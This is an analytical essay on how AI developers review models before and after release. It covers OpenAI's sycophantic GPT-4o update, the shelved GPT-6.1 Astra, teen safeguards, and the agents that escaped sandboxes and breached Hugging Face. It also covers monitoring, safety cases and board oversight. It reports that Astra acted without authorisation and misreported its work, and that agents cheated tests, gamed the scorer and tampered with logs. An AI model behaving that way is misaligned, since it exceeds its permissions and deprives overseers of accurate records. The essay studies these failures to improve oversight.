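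OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than it deserved. The test counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign of success, but training on such ratings had helped push the model towards flattery, so the model was likely to do well. The testers' unease was vaguer but more useful because it came from a different kind of evidence.

The release began on Thursday 24 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and was complete the next day. By Sunday, staff watching the early signs could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Rollback worked fairly well, but gradual release did not, because it took only about a day and everyone had the update before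 the warning signs appeared.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its review. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. For some updates, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try the model early and comment on it. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the effect to be small.

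The new rule about conflicting evidence probably matters more than the new tests, because a sycophancy test catches only sycophancy and the next fault may be one that nobody has written a test for. But OpenAI did not say how many worried testers it would take to stop a launch, so the rule still depends on the company being willing to disappoint users who like what they have tried. OpenAI's first account also promised a choice of several default personalities, which may suit different tastes but does little about sycophancy if some users would choose a flattering one.

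### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra that OpenAI shelved

Seventeen months later, behavioural tests did stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The company had designed the model to carry out complex tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help.

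Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in some tests the model kept pursuing a task without asking permission, and that it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It also did not always tell users accurately what it had done, and it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor.

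These two faults are worse together. For example, an AI agent asked to fix a program might use a password it has found to get past a locked file. If it reports this, the user can object and change the password. If it reports only that the program now works, the user has no reason to check.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* also mentions progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. Customers would probably have noticed this improvement first. But an agent that tries harder to get around obstacles may also try harder to get around a limit its user set on purpose. Jain said the right balance was difficult to find. A short trial might well have favoured the new model, since users see a finished task more easily than an unauthorised step along the way.

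OpenAI seems to have acted as it promised after the GPT-4o episode. In early 2025 it mostly used its tests for deception to track progress, and in 2026 deceptive behaviour helped to stop a release. But the company was also under unusual pressure, because in the previous ten weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts. This one decision is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less pressure.

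Outsiders can't judge how close the decision was because OpenAI has apparently not published the tests, how often the model failed them, or what result would have been good enough. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, OpenAI planned to investigate why the model had got worse and to keep refining it, but gave no new release date. None of the safety publications that OpenAI lists for 7 October to 9 November 2026 refers to GPT-6.1 Astra in its title.

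Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so the public may learn least about the models that did worst in review. Other developers could use the results of those reviews, since they are also building agents that have to be persistent without exceeding their authority.

### Harms that appear after launch

The fault in GPT-4o became obvious within three days. Other harms take months to emerge, and the public may first hear of them from a lawsuit. By August 2026 OpenAI faced multiple lawsuits over harm to young people, including deaths, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

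That month the company began a worldwide release of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 (TechRepublic, *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, 2026). It has stricter content rules, more parental controls and limits on how much the chatbot may imitate a person. Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that it isn't a separate app. ChatGPT switches to it automatically when the user is known or suspected to be a teenager.

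OpenAI could have barred teenagers from ChatGPT, but *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that a ban until adulthood would leave them less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. It adds that in a single week nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. This shows that a ban would deprive teenagers of real benefits, but not that the product is safe, because a teenager who asks about algebra may later ask about self-harm.

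The teen version depends on OpenAI correctly estimating whether someone is under 18, which it does from signals such as behaviour. An adult mistaken for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. A fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to complain, so if OpenAI judged the system by complaints, it would mostly see cases of adults treated as teenagers, which are the less dangerous errors.

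Torney and Radesky wrote on the day of the announcement that a separate version for minors was the right direction, but that OpenAI now needed to provide evidence that it worked. Two months later their organisation, the non-profit Common Sense Media, reported that one of the safeguards, alerts to parents, often came late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with ChatGPT, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. A company can run a similar test before launch by having its staff pose as teenagers and parents.

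Monitoring also fails if the company doesn't act on what it finds. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province sued OpenAI in September. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the province claimed that the company had detected violent conversations in which the shooter used ChatGPT to plan the attack, but had not alerted the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly apologised for not alerting them, as Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* notes. In October eight American states also sued, asking courts to make the company change how ChatGPT works.

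Deciding which conversations to report to the police is difficult. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that people may discuss violence because they have read the news, are writing fiction or feel afraid. If OpenAI reports too readily, it exposes private conversations and sends police to the homes of people who pose no threat, but waiting for a clear threat may leave too little time to prevent violence.

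*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes new rules about violence that OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026. ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looked harmless. It would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks, including how the attackers got their weapons. It would also be able to end a chat in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and if this happened repeatedly, OpenAI might temporarily suspend the account.

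In the same announcement, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report on violence prevention. It plans to publish the first report in early 2027 and an update every six months. The first report will cover the second half of 2026 and include data and anonymised examples, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*.

So far OpenAI has disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. To judge whether its monitoring works, readers would also need to know how many conversations its staff examined, how many referrals the police thought credible, and how many attackers had used ChatGPT without being referred. OpenAI can't fully know the last number, but it could publish the other two if the police tell it what they found.

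Some products mainly harm people who don't use them. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that they could get Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared nearly naked. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Grok posted many of these pictures publicly. The company first limited the feature to paying subscribers. It blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes only after regulators in several countries objected.

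A satisfaction trial would not have caught this, because the people making the pictures were getting what they wanted. A review could have foreseen it without any advanced science. Abusers had been making fake nudes with other software for years, and this feature let anyone take a stranger's photograph from X, alter it and publish the result there. Charging for the feature reduced the number of people who could use it but did not protect the people in the pictures.

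### The model and the product built on it

Grok's image editor became so harmful partly because it was connected to a social network. Testing the image model alone could show that it was able to undress people in photographs, but not how quickly the pictures would spread or whether the victim's classmates and colleagues would see them.

Reviewers also have to test a chatbot's memory with long user histories, including those of people who are unwell. A test on a new account won't show how ChatGPT responds to a user who has spent months telling it that his family is plotting against him, because its memory may bring those beliefs into each new conversation.

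The harm a product can do depends partly on the tools it has. A model that can only write text might give someone a bad command, but the person can still decide not to run it. An agent with access to the person's files and accounts can run the command itself. Reviewers therefore need to test the agent with the tools and permissions that customers will give it, and check its account of what it did against a log of its actions.

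Whether an answer is appropriate also depends on the user. An explanation of how a particular lock works may be fine for an adult who repairs locks but unwise for an angry fourteen-year-old. OpenAI's October rules treat teenagers differently for this reason. A test that ignores who is asking could measure only how often the model gives the explanation.

Developers can also change a product a great deal without retraining its model. OpenAI's staff reduced GPT-4o's flattery in one night by editing the system prompt. An equally small edit could make a product worse, and OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o case that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". A developer therefore has to repeat the relevant tests when it changes the instructions, adds a tool or opens the product to a younger audience.

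The company that trained a model often does not make the product that uses it. In March 2026 OpenAI released teen safety policies that outside developers can use with its open-weight model gpt-oss-safeguard to build filters for their own apps (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). In November it added practical guidance for developers and a tool to detect child sexual abuse material (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

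Such tools save a small firm a lot of work, but the firm still has to install them, set them up correctly and check that they suit its users. If it runs a homework app on a downloaded model, OpenAI can't see the conversations or roll the app back, so the firm has to do both itself.

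## What needs review before there is a product?

A model has often been working for weeks or months before its launch review begins. Developers train it on practical tasks in which it runs programs and uses tools, and they reward it when it succeeds. They test it in much the same way, and then their own staff start using it. If the model does something harmful during this period, deciding later not to release it won't help the people affected.

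### Models at work inside the company

During training and testing, a model normally works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to keep it away from other systems. The sandbox is especially important because other protections may be missing. OpenAI, for example, tested its models' hacking ability without the filters that stop customers from using them for attacks. This was sensible, since the filters would have hidden part of that ability, but it means a company may run a model with the fewest safeguards at the stage when it knows least about the model.

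Internal deployment adds other risks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that some researchers use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public model's restrictions. A malicious employee might use such a version to plan a large cyberattack, or get a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government.

A model could also do damage without a malicious employee. If it writes the code for experiments, it could change a few numbers, hide an inconvenient result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Staff might mistake this for an ordinary bug, and the damage could carry over into the next model. Companies already rely heavily on code written by models. Transformer reports that Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's code by June 2026, and that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used for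 writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months.

Most companies test unfinished products privately, and usually only their own staff are at risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

Company rules have mostly dealt with release. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical. In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI how much safety testing it required before broad internal use of a model. OpenAI pointed to its rule for Critical models and said it did not have any such models.

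### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. From 8 July, AI agents in these tests got around the controls on their sandboxes and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype. Most of the activity came from the prototype, which a launch review would not have examined because OpenAI never intended to release it.

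METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that roughly 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

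OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their test tasks. But Greenblatt (2026), one of METR's three investigators, says that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on the whole test, that they then spent days looking for ways to make the automatic scorer accept it, and that they also tried to tamper with logs. If the agents had only been looking for answers, OpenAI could have solved much of the problem by hiding the answers better. Agents that alter logs are a harder problem, because reviewers need those logs to find out what happened.

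OpenAI did not learn of its own part in the attack until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own research systems. Staff connected this activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found stolen credentials that matched the ones Hugging Face had reported losing. OpenAI made this public the next day.

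Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the prototype's model family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. This suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete, up-to-date list of where its most worrying models were running.

OpenAI had missed three earlier chances to investigate properly. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June an alert led staff to the hacking tests, but the on-call responders advised that they did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had tampered with it. They took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents'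 communication.

Staff seem to have treated these events mainly as faults in the computer systems rather than as evidence about the models. Fixing a flaw closes one way out, but a model that has learned to look for ways out will probably look for another. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and training rewarded it for a correct answer.

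Other companies besides OpenAI had this problem. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during testing, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions. Meta reported a breach of real systems too, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the two inquiries concluded

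OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls this verdict careful, given that the company had known about unauthorised internet access since late May. OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response and began a separate review of how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. The review is more relevant than the centralisation, because the alerts had worked and people had decided to carry on.

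The company described the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. That combination may well be rare, but agents have often misbehaved in broadly similar ways. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from sandboxes, and some had invented results or hidden what they had done.

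OpenAI also checked whether its product safeguards would have helped. In a test it built after the incident, the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The system that reviews agents' actions in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. The company ran these checks itself and already knew what to look for, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, OpenAI had safeguards in its products that could have helped, and it had not applied them to its research.

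METR's inquiry is more informative about the agents than about OpenAI's management. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to the opening of the report as beSpacific reprinted it, and concentrated on 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had defined. Most of the earlier warnings, which are the best evidence on how staff and managers responded, fell outside that period. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth, as The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* observes.

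The investigators also had far too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasons for what they had done. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team saw no case of the model lying to them but was not confident it would have noticed. To investigate such incidents, a company must already have records that agents can't alter and search tools that don't depend on the model under suspicion.

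In July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure, METR had said that companies should log every incident of this kind and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation. The investigators should find out which safeguards were on, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and what in its training produced the behaviour. Answering the last question requires access to the training data and the model itself. OpenAI's responders had no reason to look into it in June, when they thought they were dealing with a network problem.

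### The pauses that followed

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the breach, and of models derived from it. On 7 August the company paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter controls, after tests suggested that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards.

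OpenAI also introduced a new rule for alerts, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the tests continued because responders saw no need to stop them, but under the August rule the same doubt would be a reason to pause. The monitoring behind the alerts adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

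Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, soon after OpenAI introduced new monitoring, a model in training got limited access to the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. The company has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

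OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The September case is better evidence, because OpenAI had designed the system with the July incident in mind and it could be expected to catch that one. But in September the model still got out, two months after the first breach and despite the work on containment. The monitoring let the company react sooner, which helps only if a model can't do much harm in the first 20 minutes.

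Pausing puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI later cited the disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards across the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

### How a safety case works

After a pause, a company needs a way to decide that it can restart. On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines combine training the model to behave well, containing it, and monitoring it. OpenAI recommends penalising models that exploit flaws in their tests, storing records that nobody can change, and automatically pausing a run when there is a serious alert.

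OpenAI also advises developers not to let automatic graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked innocent, the model could learn to leave its real plans out. Monitors that read the reasoning for signs of trouble would then find nothing, even if the model behaved as badly as before.

The guidelines describe safety cases as an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI does not claim to have written complete ones. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have historically used these structured arguments to show that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model. A company can therefore write a safety case before a training run, when it has no finished model to test.

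The case starts with a claim about one system in one setting. "The model is safe" is too vague for anyone to check. Suppose instead that a company claims a planned training run will not harm any computer system outside the company. It could support this with three smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox will hold | The company's strongest existing models tried to get out for two weeks and failed | The new model may be better at this than the models that tried |
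| Monitors will notice an escape | They caught 95 of 100 escapes that staff had staged | Real escapes may be harder to spot than staged ones |
| Staff will stop the run in time | They did so in every drill | They knew that a drill was coming |

The company then has to deal with each doubt. It could repeat the escape attempts with partly trained versions of the new model, have a different team stage the escapes, and hold drills without warning. If a doubt remains, the company can narrow the claim, for example by removing certain tools from the run. It can also accept the remaining risk, but it has to say so, and someone has to approve the decision.

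A safety case also has to show that the protections don't all fail for the same reason. In this example, suppose staff put the chance of the model escaping during the run at 1%. The monitors missed 5% of the staged escapes, so the chance of an unnoticed escape seems to be 5% of 1%, or 1 in 2,000. But a model that is clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice. If the monitors would miss half of all real escapes, the chance is 1 in 200. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, concluding that each security goal needs several controls that work independently.

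An honest safety case for the July hacking tests would have been difficult to write. Its first claim would have been that the sandbox would hold, but by the end of May an internal team had seen evidence that it might not. Someone would have had to explain that evidence before the tests could go on. In practice, the information was spread across several teams, and none of them had to put it together.

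But a safety case can also become a way to justify a decision managers have already made. The people who write it usually work for the company that wants to proceed, and they can find evidence for almost any claim if they don't look hard for evidence against it. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposals would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted whether even that would be enough.

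### OpenAI's three stages

The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not what happens when staff or customers start using the model. OpenAI's scheme of 18 November covers every stage, with a safety review before a model moves to the next.

| Stage | What the model does | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and takes tests in sandboxes, with no live internet access during frontier training | Containment and monitoring |
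| Internal deployment | Does practical work for employees, who can give it access to the internet, company messages and code | The model's own good behaviour, limits built into the system and live monitoring |
| External deployment | Works for customers and the public | The model's own good behaviour and limits built into the system |

During training, OpenAI can't yet trust the model, so it tries to keep the model away from anything important. Employees who want the model's help with real work have to give it real access, and the company then depends much more on the model behaving well. The review between research and internal deployment is therefore at least as important as the one before launch. Once deployed internally, the model may be able to read the company's private messages and change its code, and few outsiders would ever hear about a mistake.

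OpenAI also tests "monitorability", or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability is useful to measure before giving a model more access, because a new model can be both more capable and harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the monitoring that worked for the predecessor may no longer be enough.

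A review between stages would not have prevented the July breach, because the agents were still in the research stage. The measures that apply within that stage would have mattered more, namely the ban on live internet access, the constant monitoring and the tests in which OpenAI's own models repeatedly try to break out. OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, with oversight from a board committee. That wording does not make clear whether the group examines every move to internal deployment or only those referred to it.

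### Anthropic's 14-day rule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Scripps News explains that the rule is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds and improves its successors without human intervention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants the law to impose limits of this kind, with a much longer wait.

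The rule applies to an important part of Anthropic's work. In November METR estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tech Trenches reports that METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. However, researchers can continue capabilities research with the previous model during the two weeks, so the company loses only the extra help that the new one would have given.

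Two weeks is long enough to find some problems. Staff can run the standard tests, let red teams work on the model and read a large sample of its reasoning. The GPT-4o update showed its main fault within three days, and METR's team learned a good deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days on site. But OpenAI's staff had about seven weeks between the first warnings in May and the breach in July, and still didn't recognise what they were seeing. A waiting period achieves little if nobody has decided what to look for or what result would extend it.

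Rare behaviour is harder to find in two weeks. Suppose a new model tampers with its records in one of every 100,000 tasks, and staff give it 50,000 test tasks during the waiting period. Even if they would recognise every case of tampering, there is only about a 39% chance that one would occur during the tests. Once the whole company is using the model, it might do a million tasks in a short time and tamper in about ten of them. Subtle sabotage of research is even harder to find, since it may come to light only when later experiments fail.

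The exemption for safety work makes sense as part of a limit on the speed of research. Safety staff have to use the model to test it, and they may need its help to build better defences. Stopping their work too would waste much of the two weeks. But safety work can bring a model close to sensitive systems, such as the code for monitors or the tests used to decide whether it is safe. If the model did have harmful aims, this work would give it a good opportunity to pursue them, so the exempt work still needs close monitoring.

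It is also hard to say which work is exempt. Suppose researchers use the new model to find flaws in training tasks that let models cheat. This is safety work because it makes future models more honest, but it also makes them more capable, since they have to learn the real skill instead of cheating. Similarly, a safety team might build a faster tool for running experiments that a capabilities team then uses. A researcher could honestly describe either project as safety work.

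Anthropic draws this line for itself and gains commercially if the line is generous. Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could judge difficult cases, but Tech Trenches points out that the essay doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the model or publishing the record. An outside evaluator working inside the company could do the checking, though thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

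A simple log would make the rule much easier to check. For each job that used the new model during the 14 days, staff would record which team ran it, what it was for and who later used the results. Someone outside the capabilities teams could then examine the doubtful cases. If a large share of the "safety" jobs ended up in the next model's training code, Anthropic would know the exemption was too wide.

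## Who inside the company can stop a training run or a release?

A safety case or a waiting period is useful only if someone can refuse to go ahead when the results are bad. The people involved in such decisions have very different powers, though companies tend to describe them all as providing oversight. Some can only advise, someone makes the decision, someone else may be able to veto it, and the board can remove the person who made it.

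Suppose testers find on Monday that a new model, due to launch on Thursday, hides its mistakes. An adviser can urge the chief executive to wait, but the chief executive can launch anyway. A committee with a veto can block the launch against his wishes. The board can dismiss him, but unless it also orders the launch stopped, his deputy may go ahead as planned.

OpenAI and Anthropic divide these powers as follows:

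| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Specialists who draft and criticise the risk assessment |
| Decide | Chief executive, or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Veto | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from rivals' models |
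| Remove the chief executive | Company board, whose members the Foundation appoints and can remove | Company board, four of whose seven members the Trust elects and can remove |

### OpenAI's advisers, chief executive and safety committee

Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Sam Altman, the chief executive, or someone he designates decides whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk.

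Advisers who depend on the chief executive for reappointment have some reason to soften bad news. But OpenAI has promised to record the group's decisions and reasoning, so a chief executive who ignores a warning should leave evidence of it.

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of OpenAI directors, can overrule Altman, though it could not at first. The board created the committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). He has since left the committee. By February 2025, it could delay a major release until the company had dealt with its concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

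When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee kept its powers, and they became part of an agreement with California. OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' returns. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls this company and holds 26% of its shares. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for the promises in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

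The committee belongs to the Foundation, not to the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also promised a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with its practice before the restructuring. On these subjects, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the deal envisaged a "pretty active role" for the committee.

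A right to halt a release is weaker than a right to approve it when the committee is busy or badly informed, because the release goes ahead by default instead of waiting for the committee's approval. The contract should settle which right applies in practice. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security matter.

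It is even less clear whether the committee can stop a training run. The memorandum mentions halting only in connection with releases. The committee's approval right may well extend to training, since it also reviews safety practices in "model development", but nobody outside OpenAI can be sure. The gap is serious because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never going to reach a release decision.

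The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain. He said that its requests for more information had also delayed other models, and that there had been no pushback. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

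It is also unknown whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes before the July breach. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. A few people with other jobs can't read the logs of thousands of agents, so they probably rely on what managers choose to report.

### Two boards with almost the same members

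The Foundation's most drastic power is to remove the company's directors. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they might have to remove themselves. The law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards after the restructuring, also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

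Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the information its members regularly get, but he cannot vote. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, were not on the company's board.

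OpenAI apparently met this deadline in September 2026, when it appointed Paul Christiano. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and in 2023 he was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government on AI, but has to stay out of anything involving OpenAI and out of all model evaluations, so his appointment leaves the government with less expertise for its own testing.

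In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked outsiders to judge developers by verifiable behaviour and results. A director who says this publicly in his first week is unlikely to approve every proposal, but he still needs other directors' support to block a release.

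### Anthropic's Trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly has power over the board. It is designed to have five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But it can elect and remove four of the seven directors, and a majority of the board can dismiss him.

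Since Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, its seven co-founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. They hold these votes through a single special share and decide by majority how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Ordinary shares carry the remaining 49.9%, however many of them investors buy, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

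This arrangement protects Anthropic from investors who want a risky model released sooner, but not from its founders if they want the same thing. Suppose the trustees learn that Amodei is about to release a model they consider dangerous. They can't block the release themselves, but they can try to persuade the four directors they elected, who could outvote the other three the same day. If those directors disagree, the trustees have to find replacements, which might take weeks, while a release can reach all of a company's users in about a day, as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did.

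Anthropic did not design the Trust for emergencies of this kind. It expected the trustees to leave day-to-day decisions alone and to influence the incentives of the company's leaders, for example by making sure that the leaders did not put being first to market above everything else. The Trust could do this well and still have no say over a particular model.

Anthropic's prospectus for investors leaves it unclear who has the final say over a release. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly clarifies this by naming who judges a risk assessment, but Anthropic can revise the policy much more easily than its corporate structure.

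The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the October filing were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Frazier's remark suggests that they have no express veto either. Unlike the trustees, directors may own shares, and Financial Express reports that Liddell proposed to buy $3 million worth in the listing. A delayed release could therefore cost him money, though that need not make him a bad judge of safety.

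Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic included this provision because it considered the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Shareholders who found the Trust inconvenient could also use the provision. However, any change to the present structure needs substantial agreement among several parties.

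### Google, Meta and xAI

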